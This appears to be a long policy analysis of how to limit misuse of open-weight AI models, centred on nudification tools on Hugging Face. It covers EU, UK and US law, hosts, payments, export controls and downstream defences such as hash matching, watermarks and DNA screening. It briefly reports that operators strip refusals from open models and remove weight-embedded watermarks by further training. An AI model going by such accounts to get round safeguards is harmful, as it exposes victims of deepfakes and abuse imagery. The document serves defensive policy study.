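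The researchers gave each of the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request to make her topless. Seven complied. They did not try to bypass any safeguards. Most of the models were general image editors, and according to WIRED, none was presented as a nudification tool.

The researchers also collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task. They had a language model, GLM-5.2, read the source code of those that produced images or video and look for content filters. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the request or the uploaded picture. Most of the filters it found were Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which looks for nudity. The audit could miss protections that do not appear in a Space's own code, but the test of the nine models suggests most had little protection elsewhere.

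To find out what people asked for, Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing Spaces of their own that recorded each request and returned an error message. In one week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. Another language model, Gemma 4, sorted them, and the researchers checked some of its decisions by hand:

- 73% of the submissions were sexual, or about 790.
- 83% of the sexual requests, about 655, sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 95% of these people were women.
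- 6.7% of the sexual requests, about 53, targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound for such tools because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. They recorded nothing that could identify users, so they could not tell how many people made the requests. The percentage could be too high if people with sexual requests were more likely to reword them and try again after an error. The researchers also could not tell how many of the uploaded pictures showed real people. The results still make it hard to argue that abuse of these tools is rare.

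### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about moderation before the magazine published its article on July 28, 2026. Some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, though possibly for other reasons.

By July 30, Hugging Face had in response acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and was working on it, according to reports cited in a letter to Delangue from Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The company had also reportedly said that it was technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked it to say, by August 20, what the obstacles were and how many tools it had removed. In France, the children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the police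 reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom, according to Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026).

Bouchaud disputes the technical claim, telling WIRED that Hugging Face "can easily filter what is coming in and coming out". A single filter for every Space could be difficult to build, because each Space is a separate program that handles requests in its own way. But Hugging Face would not need to filter all 1.5 million Spaces to guard against misuse of the ones that edit pictures of people.

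Hugging Face could also test Spaces from outside. An August 5 update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can produce non-consensual intimate images. The group ran it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could. Because the test checks what a tool does, renaming or altering a file does not defeat it. Many of the tools that fail also have ordinary uses, so Hugging Face could require developers to add a filter and remove only the tools whose developers refuse.

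Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face and, according to The Next Web, promised to leave it open. Hugging Face could stay open to all developers and still require filters on tools that run on its own servers.

### Hosted models, rented machines and private computers

A company's power over an operator depends on whose machine runs the model and who controls the software on it.

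| | Hosted model | Rented machine | Private computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the software | The host, or a developer under its rules | The customer | The owner |
| Can the company see requests? | Yes, if it monitors the service | Usually not | No |
| Can it block a single output? | Yes | Usually not | No |
| Can it cut off the operator? | Yes | Yes, by closing the account | No |

A company that rents out servers knows who pays for them and can act on a complaint or a police request. It usually does not look at what customers run, and many customers rent a server to keep their data confidential. Routine inspection would expose the data of hospitals and law firms as well as that of criminals. Identity checks and a quick response to complaints are less intrusive, but they work only after someone has noticed the misuse.

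Hosts can probably do a good deal to limit nudification. Bouchaud and Semenzin report that people usually generate nudified images through cloud services instead of on their own machines. A host that cut off one of these services would therefore affect all its users, at least until the service found another host.

The same measure would do little against people who already run image generators at home, such as the offenders the Internet Watch Foundation has observed. Hosts have more influence over the use of large language models, because the most capable open ones need a rented machine or expensive hardware. However, a smaller model may be enough for simpler crimes.

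### App stores, search engines and advertising

Many people use an altered model through an app or website that someone else has built on it, and never visit a repository. App stores can remove these apps, search engines can leave the websites out of their results, and social networks can refuse advertisements for either.

On December 2, 2026, the day an EU ban on nudification tools took effect, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps from spreading through their services. The Romanian news report *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* notes that app stores are often the main way people reach these apps.

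Removing apps has less effect if people can get the same result elsewhere. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) reports the argument that a ban on apps misses the tools on Hugging Face, which need not be apps. Repositories can also carry advertising. Bouchaud and Semenzin found pages on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved a person's face. A moderator can recognise such a page by reading it, without running any model.

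The closure of one site has not removed the wider supply of nudification tools. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* called them "as entrenched as ever" at the end of 2025, even though the deepfake site MrDeepFakes had closed that year.

### Whether payment companies should decide

Payment companies have influence over sites that sell something. Civitai depended on memberships and sales of Buzz, so losing card payments threatened its business. The people who uploaded deepfake models had much less money at stake. Hawkins and colleagues found that users had tipped them almost 1.5 million Buzz, worth about $1,500, or roughly 4 cents per model. Few of them can have uploaded the models for the money, which helps explain why they were willing to upload them again to a site where downloads were free.

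Critics of this pressure object that it lets payment companies censor lawful material. A few companies process most card payments, and a site they drop may not survive. They can therefore impose rules that no parliament has passed, often without explaining them or offering an appeal. Civitai's ban covered every model of a real person, not only those meant for pornography. 404 Media found that the deleted models included two of Vladimir Putin, which people could have used for satire. Pressure on sexual content in general could also harm adults who make it with consent. Bouchaud and Semenzin state that they do not oppose pornography or AI-generated sexual content as such.

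One reply is that a payment company is a business too and should not have to earn fees from abuse. Another is that Civitai's rules had failed, because tens of thousands of models had accumulated while the site officially opposed sexual images of real people. Payment companies could answer part of the objection by limiting their demands to sexual material made without consent, publishing their rules, giving sites time to comply and allowing appeals.

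The objection applies more strongly to banning all models of real people than to demanding that a site enforce its own consent rules. But a narrow rule is hard to apply to adapters. The same adapter can produce a clothed politician with one image generator and a naked one with another, so a repository that allows it for satire also supplies it for pornography. Requiring consent for every model of a real person avoids this problem but rules out most satire, since few politicians would consent.

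## Laws on developers, distributors and operators

A payment company can only stop doing business with a site, while a government can fine the site's owner or imprison its users. Most new AI laws apply to companies that develop or supply AI. People who run a downloaded model for themselves face more legal risk from ordinary criminal law.

The table covers four of the new rules. A private operator here means someone who runs a model at home for their own purposes.

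| Rule | Whom it binds | Main duty or ban | Maximum penalty | Start | Private operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation, plus risk management for the most powerful models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | August 2025 | Not covered |
| EU ban on AI-generated sexual imagery | Suppliers and users of AI systems | No non-consensual intimate imagery or CSAM | €35 million or 7% of turnover | December 2026 | Disputed |
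| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Publish a safety framework and report incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | Not covered |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | Similar to California's | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 | Not covered |

### Open models under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. A developer normally has to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the law firm Cooley, the European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026.

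Article 53 of the Act exempts open-source models from the first two duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Meta's Llama licence probably does not qualify, because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get separate permission.

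A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer then has to test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. At six calculations per parameter for each token, the totals for two open models from 2024 are roughly:

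Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It performed about as well as Llama 3.1 on many tests, yet it was trained with only a third of the computation that triggers the presumption. The threshold is therefore a better measure of training computation than of danger. Newer open models have probably used more computation, and the Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold.

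A voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the code acknowledges that open models are hard to monitor after release. The code instead encourages safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the people who build on the model.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can legally become its provider and take on a developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. Harmful fine-tuning needs far less. The model in *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtered training data, took about 2.3 × 10²² calculations to train, which puts the threshold at about 7.6 × 10²¹. The longest attack on the model used about 1.26 × 10¹⁹, or one six-hundredth of that threshold.

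### Frontier laws in California and New York

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. They must also publish a report when they deploy a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

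The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. But it lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could publish the weights of a dangerous model without breaking the law if it described the risks honestly and followed its own framework.

Incident reporting is less useful for open models, because a developer that cannot see how people use its model may never learn of an incident. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough for the main duties to apply.

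New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, closely follows California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law exempts open-weight models. Both apply to training on a very large scale, so they don't cover a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals. Many open models also fall outside both laws. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about a thirtieth of the computing that would bring it under SB 53.

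### The EU ban on AI-generated sexual imagery

In 2026 the EU added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists prohibited uses of AI. One covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person made without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. The Commission's original proposal of November 2025 did not include the bans, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each called for such a ban in March 2026.

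The bans cover placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service and using it. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits supplying a system in two cases:

- Producing the banned material is the system's "intended purpose".
- Such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

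The first case covers an app sold for undressing people. The second can cover a general image editor that was not designed for that purpose, such as the seven on Hugging Face that failed AI Forensics' test.

The recitals, the explanatory part of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list safeguards that a provider could use, including cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters on requests and outputs, and ways to detect and report abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

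Most of these safeguards depend on whoever runs the model. For someone who publishes only weights, data cleaning and refusal training are the main options on the list, and an operator can undo both. Under the recitals, a provider must take corrective measures when people get round a safeguard, but only those that are reasonable given its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". For a downloaded model, this may mean little more than publishing a better version and no longer distributing the old one.

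The ban applies only if an image shows intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, so it does not cover a fake picture of a woman in a bikini. It also excludes cartoonish depictions and tools that only sharpen or brighten an existing intimate picture.

### Adapters and bare weights

The bans apply to AI systems. Under the AI Act, a model is a component of a system, and it becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. A Hugging Face Space with an upload button and a text box is clearly a system, but an adapter on a download page may not be one, even if its only purpose is to make nude pictures of a particular woman.

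In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish digital rights blog, Alexandersson (2026) points out that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems. He thinks the ban can cover someone who modifies a general model and supplies a finished system for making the banned material, but finds it less obvious that the ban covers distributing the weights alone.

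Much also depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification". Loading an adapter takes a few clicks but can completely change what an image generator produces. If loading one is not a significant modification, almost any open image generator that accepts adapters could be illegal without strong safeguards. If it is, the developer of a general-purpose generator is not responsible for one of the most common ways to make sexual deepfakes, and the person who made the adapter may not be responsible either, because an adapter is not a system.

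The Commission could clarify both points in its guidelines on the bans. Its draft is open for public comment until January 8, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Whether the ban covers private users

The Act calls the user of a system a deployer. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material, so producing a banned image by accident isn't an offence. A deployer who leaves out every filter but makes lawful pictures doesn't break the ban either, even if the provider should have supplied a filter. The EU therefore doesn't require operators in general to keep the safeguards they receive.

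It is doubtful that the ban applies to private individuals, although Alexandersson writes that it does. The AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities, and the 2026 amendment did not change it. A man who makes fake nudes of a colleague on his own computer and shows them to nobody may therefore fall outside the Act. If he builds a website that makes such images for paying customers, he becomes a provider, and the ban clearly applies to him.

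National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement. The AI Office handles cases in which one company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines. Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

The maximum fine sounds severe, but small companies pay less. For a large company, the limit is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A nudification service with sales of €2 million a year would face at most

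7% × €2 million = €140,000

The fine could be less than the operator earns in a good month, so an order to shut down the service may matter more. An anonymous operator outside the EU may not pay the fine at all.

### British offences for possessing a tool

The UK has instead written offences that anyone can commit, whether or not they run a business. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed to create child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers electronic information made or adapted for this purpose as well as programs, so it can apply to an adapter that does nothing on its own. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban nudification tools.

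A possession offence lets prosecutors charge a suspect who has an adapter trained on abuse images, even if police find no pictures because the suspect has deleted them. The offence does not cover ordinary image generators that people misuse, since their developers did not make them for abuse. Extending it to these generators would criminalise millions of people who have installed Stable Diffusion.

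### Permission to test for illegal output

Developers cannot easily check whether a model can produce child sexual abuse material, because a successful test creates some. The EU's ban on this material allows for a defence under national law, known as "without right", for people with a legitimate reason to make it. The recitals give as examples investigations by the authorities and testing whether a system complies with the ban. The defence depends on each country's law, so it may protect a researcher in one member state but not in another.

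In November 2025, the UK government proposed a law that would let it authorise AI companies and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can generate child sexual abuse material. Requiring authorisation keeps offenders from claiming that they were only doing research. But it also excludes independent researchers without approval, who have found many of the failures in open models.

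Testing whether a model will produce non-consensual images of adults is legally simpler, because the EU ban protects only identifiable people. AI Forensics ran its test with an AI-generated picture of a woman who does not exist.

### Criminal liability of operators

Older criminal laws apply to what people make or do, whatever software they use. A fraudster who writes scam messages with an altered model still commits fraud. British law has long treated realistic computer-made images of child abuse like photographs, and making them can bring up to ten years in prison. Since February 2026 it has also been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, even if the creator never shares it.

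A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sexual deepfakes by June 2027, but only if the creator makes them accessible to the public. Each country decides whether people may make such images for themselves.

In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, with using Stable Diffusion to produce obscene images of children. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects possession of obscene material at home. That protection does not cover images of real children. The judge let the charges of producing and distributing the images stand, and the government appealed the dismissal.

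According to prosecutors, the investigation began after Instagram reported Anderegg for sending images to a 15-year-old boy. If he had kept the images on his computer, nobody would have had a reason to investigate him. The main weakness of criminal law here is that crimes are hard to detect when offenders run models on their own computers, and longer sentences do not deter people who expect not to be caught.

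Operators who offer a service are easier to find because they need customers. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites under existing laws, including those against unfair competition. Several of the sites went offline, and one company settled for $100,000 in 2025. Other sites blocked visitors from California but remained available elsewhere.

### Licences that restrict use

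Many developers publish open weights under a licence that prohibits harmful uses. Meta's Llama licence includes a policy against using the models for weapons, fraud and child exploitation, among other things. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion under a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which has a similar list and requires anyone who shares the model or an altered version to pass on the restrictions. Other developers set no such conditions; Z.ai, for example, published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use.

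Normally only the developer can enforce a licence. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake did not agree to the licence, so she cannot sue for its breach, although she may have other claims. The developer has to find the operator, prove what they did with the model and sue in a country whose courts will act. Whether copyright protects weights is also unsettled, because a machine calculates them. If it doesn't, the developer may have to rely on contract law, which binds only people who accepted the terms, and someone who got the file from a third party may never have seen them.

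*Beyond the Binary* illustrates how hard it is to enforce a licence with the allegation that the Chinese military used Meta's models, although the licence explicitly prohibited it. If a government can openly ignore the terms, Meta is even less likely to be able to enforce them against an anonymous user running a model on a gaming computer.

Licences have more effect on companies that have lawyers and a reputation to lose, and they give a repository a clear reason to delete a file. They can therefore restrain operators who are careless or who follow rules they dislike, but breaking a licence adds nothing to the risk a criminal already runs.

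### Export controls and published weights

Export controls require a government licence to send specified goods, software or technology abroad. In the US, they can also apply when a company gives technology to a foreign national inside the country, which officials call a deemed export.

In June 2026 the US government used export controls on two closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the department made an exception for some trusted partners on June 26. Fable 5 returned on July 1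 with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions.

The order worked because every request passed through Anthropic's servers. Access to a published model can't be cut off this way, and American export rules generally exempt published information. A January 2025 rule controlling exports of some advanced model weights left out open ones. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Trump administration is not enforcing the earlier controls even for closed models.

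Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. A government has the most power before publication, when one company holds the only copies. Afterwards, it can restrict the chips needed to train the next model, and the companies that host large models or rent out the machines to run them. An order to a hosting company works much like the order to Anthropic, but it has no effect on a model small enough to run at home.

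An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to verify the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. It adds that export controls do little about domestic misuse. For example, they would not cover an American who uses an American model to attack an American hospital, because nothing is exported.

### Proposals in Washington

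In late April 2026, members of the US House of Representatives attended a demonstration of models with their refusals removed, according to WXXI News. Andy Ogles, a Republican who attended, said afterwards that such software could be used to "build weapons of mass destruction". The research centre that hosted the demonstration receives support from the Department of Homeland Security.

Much of the debate since then has concerned Chinese models. Lawfare describes a proposal to make companies liable for hosting them, and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table". Such liability would give American companies a strong reason to drop Chinese models, but it would apply equally to services with careful filters and services with none, and it would not cover private copies of the same models. A rule that made hosts liable for failing to take reasonable precautions,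 wherever the model came from, would address misuse more directly.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the US should abandon export controls that don't work and recognise that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act. Tech Policy Press would also place duties on developers. It calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that these models should not be exempt from requirements to reduce risk, because their ordinary use can cause foreseeable harm.

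### Developers in other countries

An American or European law cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model in China. If American developers had to withhold their weights, users would probably switch to Chinese models. Another article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development could shift the spread of open AI toward China without slowing Chinese progress.

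Many users have already switched to Chinese models. According to the National Law Review, these models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models. Roughly 40% of new altered models on Hugging Face were based on Alibaba's Qwen models. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all AI users, but the Hugging Face figure directly concerns people who modify open models.

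The objection is strongest against laws that depend on the developer's cooperation. A ban on using or supplying a tool applies in the EU regardless of where the underlying model came from. German authorities can still act against a German company that builds a nudification app on a Chinese image editor.

China may also limit the supply of open weights. Trivium China's July 2026 podcast *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discusses reports that the Chinese commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) about tighter export controls, which might restrict sending model weights abroad. By October, the government had proposed new export controls. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off its open models but is not doing so now. If it did, new Chinese weights would become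 harder to get, but operators would keep the ones they already have.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers (2026) asks whether a ban on open-weight models could be implemented. A government could order repositories to delete a model and forbid companies to use it. Most companies would obey, which would end many lawful uses along with any careless ones, but the people most determined to misuse the model would be the least likely to delete it. To find the remaining copies, the police would have to search private computers for files that look like any other large file.

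This is a good argument against banning a model that millions of people already have. It is a weaker argument against banning a model that nobody has published yet, or adapters made for abuse. Banning those burdens few lawful users, and it gives the police grounds to act when they find such a file in another investigation.

### Burdens on lawful research

A rule broad enough to cover dangerous models can also restrict the people who study them. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that rules meant to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making it more likely. One way this could happen is through deemed-export rules, under which a laboratory testing whether a model gives dangerous biological advice may need a licence before it can show the results to a foreign colleague in the next room. The laboratory might then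 leave the colleague out of the work or skip the test.

None of the laws described here forbids removing refusals from a language model in itself. Security researchers who need a model that will handle malicious code, as Hugging Face's staff did in July 2026, can therefore use one with its refusals removed, and Philipp Emanuel Weidmann's refusal-removal tool can stay online. A law against such tools would have to exempt legitimate testers, and the British approach of authorising them in advance would be slow for someone investigating an attack in progress.

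In the US, any law that restricts publishing weights may also face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections anyway. A court would probably more readily uphold a rule that covers particular dangerous abilities and provides a quick decision and a right of appeal than a general requirement to ask permission before publishing a model.

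## Stopping harm after the model has produced its output

An operator who has stripped a model of every safeguard still has to use its output to cause harm. A deepfake needs an audience, a plan for making a virus needs materials, and attack code needs a computer with an unpatched flaw. Each of these can involve a third party, such as a social network, a DNA manufacturer or a software company, that can intervene without the operator's cooperation and without knowing which model produced the output.

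### Matching known abuse images

Hash matching is one of the most widely used checks on uploaded pictures. Platforms that look for child sexual abuse material mostly use perceptual hashes, which are similar for pictures that look similar, unlike the file hashes that identify exact copies of a deleted model. The best-known system is Microsoft's PhotoDNA.

Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the UK communications regulator, works through a simplified version:

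1. The program turns the picture grey and shrinks it.
2. It divides the picture into a grid of 5 × 5 squares and averages the colour of each square.
3. It gives each square a 1 or a 0, depending on whether the square is brighter or darker than the average of all of them.
4. It joins the 25 digits into a hash, such as 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

The platform then compares this hash with a database of hashes of known illegal pictures. A simple measure of distance is the share of digits that differ:

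distance = differing digits ÷ total digits

If resizing a known picture changes 2 of the 25 digits, the distance is 0.08. A platform with a threshold of 0.1 would treat the two pictures as the same. A higher threshold would catch more heavily edited copies but also more innocent pictures.

Hashing compares whole pictures and does not recognise who or what they show, so two very different photographs of the same hamburger, to use Ofcom's example, should not match. A newly generated picture of a known abuse victim therefore will not match anything on a hash list. Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) often see such pictures, according to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. When they find one realistic enough to count as a photograph under UK law, they add it to the IWF's hash list so that platforms can block copies of it. But someone with an image generator can make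 another picture in seconds, which will not be on the list.

### Classifiers for new material

Companies use classifiers to find images of child sexual abuse that nobody has catalogued. A classifier estimates from the image itself whether it shows abuse. *Understanding CSAM detection*, from the industry body Tech Coalition, describes companies using classifiers alongside hash matching and signals from users' behaviour.

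Classifiers can catch new synthetic images, but their mistakes add up on a large platform. If a platform checks 100 million harmless pictures a day and its classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff would have 100,000 false alarms to review every day.

More than 800 scientists and researchers told the European Parliament that current systems cannot reliably detect known or new abuse material across hundreds of millions of users, as Help Net Security's *EU Parliament backs extension of CSAM detection rules until 2027* (2026) reports. IWF's *Separating fact from fiction* replies that perceptual hashing has existed for decades and recognises pictures even after cropping or resizing. This defends hash matching well for known images, but detecting new synthetic images depends on classifiers, and the scientists' objection is stronger there.

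Platforms also need legal permission to scan private messages. In the EU this comes from a temporary exemption to privacy law, which lapsed on April 3, 2026. Antena 3's *UE a lăsat să expire legea care permitea scanarea*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, notes that during a similar gap in 2021, reports of abuse material from EU accounts fell by 58% over 18 weeks. The fall shows how much detection depends on scanning, but it is weak evidence of whether abuse itself declined. In July 2026 the EU allowed scanning again, except on encrypted services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026). The new permission runs until April 2028.

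### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) puts the half-year figure at 6,310 still images, 40% more than the 2025 total.

IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025 combined. Of these, 8,029 date from 2025, which leaves about 7,000 for 2024.

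| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the published figure |

Still images fell by about a third in 2025, while videos went from almost none to thousands. The charity's analysts think some offenders switched from pictures to video after developers released several open video models that year. The 2026 increase in still images starts from that low year, but they found nearly as many in six months as in all of 2024.

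These counts cover pictures and videos that analysts found or received and judged both realistic and criminal under UK law. They depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, and they leave out whatever offenders keep on their own computers. They may also miss the most convincing fakes. According to Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026), analysts identify AI-generated material partly by obvious mistakes in the picture, and better generators make fewer of them. In 2025, AI-generated images made up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the charity acted on.

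### Watermarks built into the weights

A watermark is a pattern that software can detect but people cannot see. If every image generator added one, platforms could at least recognise synthetic pictures. When a separate program adds the watermark, an operator can leave that program out, just as they can leave out a content filter.

In 2023, researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria introduced Stable Signature, which puts the watermark into the model's weights. It trains the generator's decoder, the part that produces the full-size picture, to hide a 48-bit code in every image. An unmarked picture matches about half the bits by chance. If the detector requires at least 41 matches, it will wrongly identify about 3 in 10 million unmarked pictures as watermarked.

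This watermark stays in place if the operator does nothing, but other researchers found in 2024 that further training could remove it with little loss of picture quality. An operator can also use an older generator that never had a watermark. A watermark is good evidence that a picture is synthetic, but a picture without one may still be synthetic. A watermark also does not show whether the person in the picture consented.

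### The 48-hour rule and matching by victims

If a platform does not detect an intimate image, the victim can ask the platform to remove it. Since May 19, 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms that mainly carry user-posted material to run a removal process. The law covers both real intimate images and "digital forgeries", which a reasonable viewer could not tell from real ones.

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that it is non-consensual and gives contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known copies. The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) puts the maximum civil fine at $53,088 per violation. Email and broadband providers are exempt.

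The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the removal duty, sent warning letters to several platforms as soon as the duty took effect, according to the National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026). In September the FTC told victims where to complain if a platform misses the deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). Warnings and complaints can lead to fines, but they do not show how many images platforms have removed or how quickly.

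Platforms have to look only for identical copies, according to the National Law Review's *What Platforms Need to Know About Compliance* (2026). Someone with an adapter trained on a woman's face can post a new picture after each removal, and she has to find it and send another request. Even when a platform meets the 48-hour deadline, other people may have saved the picture before it was removed.

Victims can also help platforms block an image before anyone posts it. StopNCII, a free service for adults run by the British charity SWGfL, calculates a hash of the image on the victim's device and shares the hash with participating companies, so the picture never leaves the device. The FTC encourages platforms to add the hashes of images they have removed to the service. The service works well for a photograph that a former partner threatens to publish, but less well for deepfakes, because the victim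 needs a copy of the picture and may not know that it exists.

Under-18s in the UK can use a similar service, Report Remove. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* records 420 reports of suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The suspected fakes include pictures edited without AI.

### Screening orders for DNA

A model can describe how to make a virus, but someone still has to make it. For many viruses, this would involve buying synthetic DNA, which specialist companies produce to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of sequences of concern, such as genes from dangerous viruses or genes that code for toxins. If it finds a close match, an expert examines the order. The company also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate reason to want the material.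 It can then refuse to ship the DNA.

This barrier depends on enough companies taking part. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to screening. The group estimates that they account for about 80% of the world's capacity. A buyer they refuse can look for a company outside the group. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, in which case screening has to be built into the machine or happen when someone buys it.

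The rules leave much to these companies' discretion. A 2024 US framework required recipients of federal research money to buy only from providers that screen, but did not bind privately funded buyers. A May 2025 executive order gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The UK's October 2024 screening guidance is voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in its Biotech Act in December 2025, but the European Parliament and the member states must approve them before companies have to comply.

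Tests have found serious gaps in screening. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for harmless pieces of a pandemic virus with 38 providers, and 36 shipped them. In 2025, Microsoft scientists and colleagues reported that screening programs missed many AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Software updates raised detection to an average of about 97% for the versions most likely to work, without anyone having to alter or recall the AI tools. The scientists did not make the proteins, so it is unclear how many would have been dangerous.

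The great advantage of screening orders for synthetic DNA is that refusing one can stop an attack before anyone is hurt. Screening does nothing against weapons that don't need synthetic DNA, and it is less useful if a model can guide someone to another source of the same material.

### Repairing software before attackers use its flaws

Many cyberattacks exploit a flaw in software and stop working on a computer once its owner installs a repair for that flaw. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws and write the repairs. In the 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 deliberately planted flaws and repaired 43 of them.

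Early access to strong closed models gives defenders a few months before open models catch up. In that time, defenders have to find the flaws in a piece of software, the software's developers have to write and test repairs, and users have to install them.

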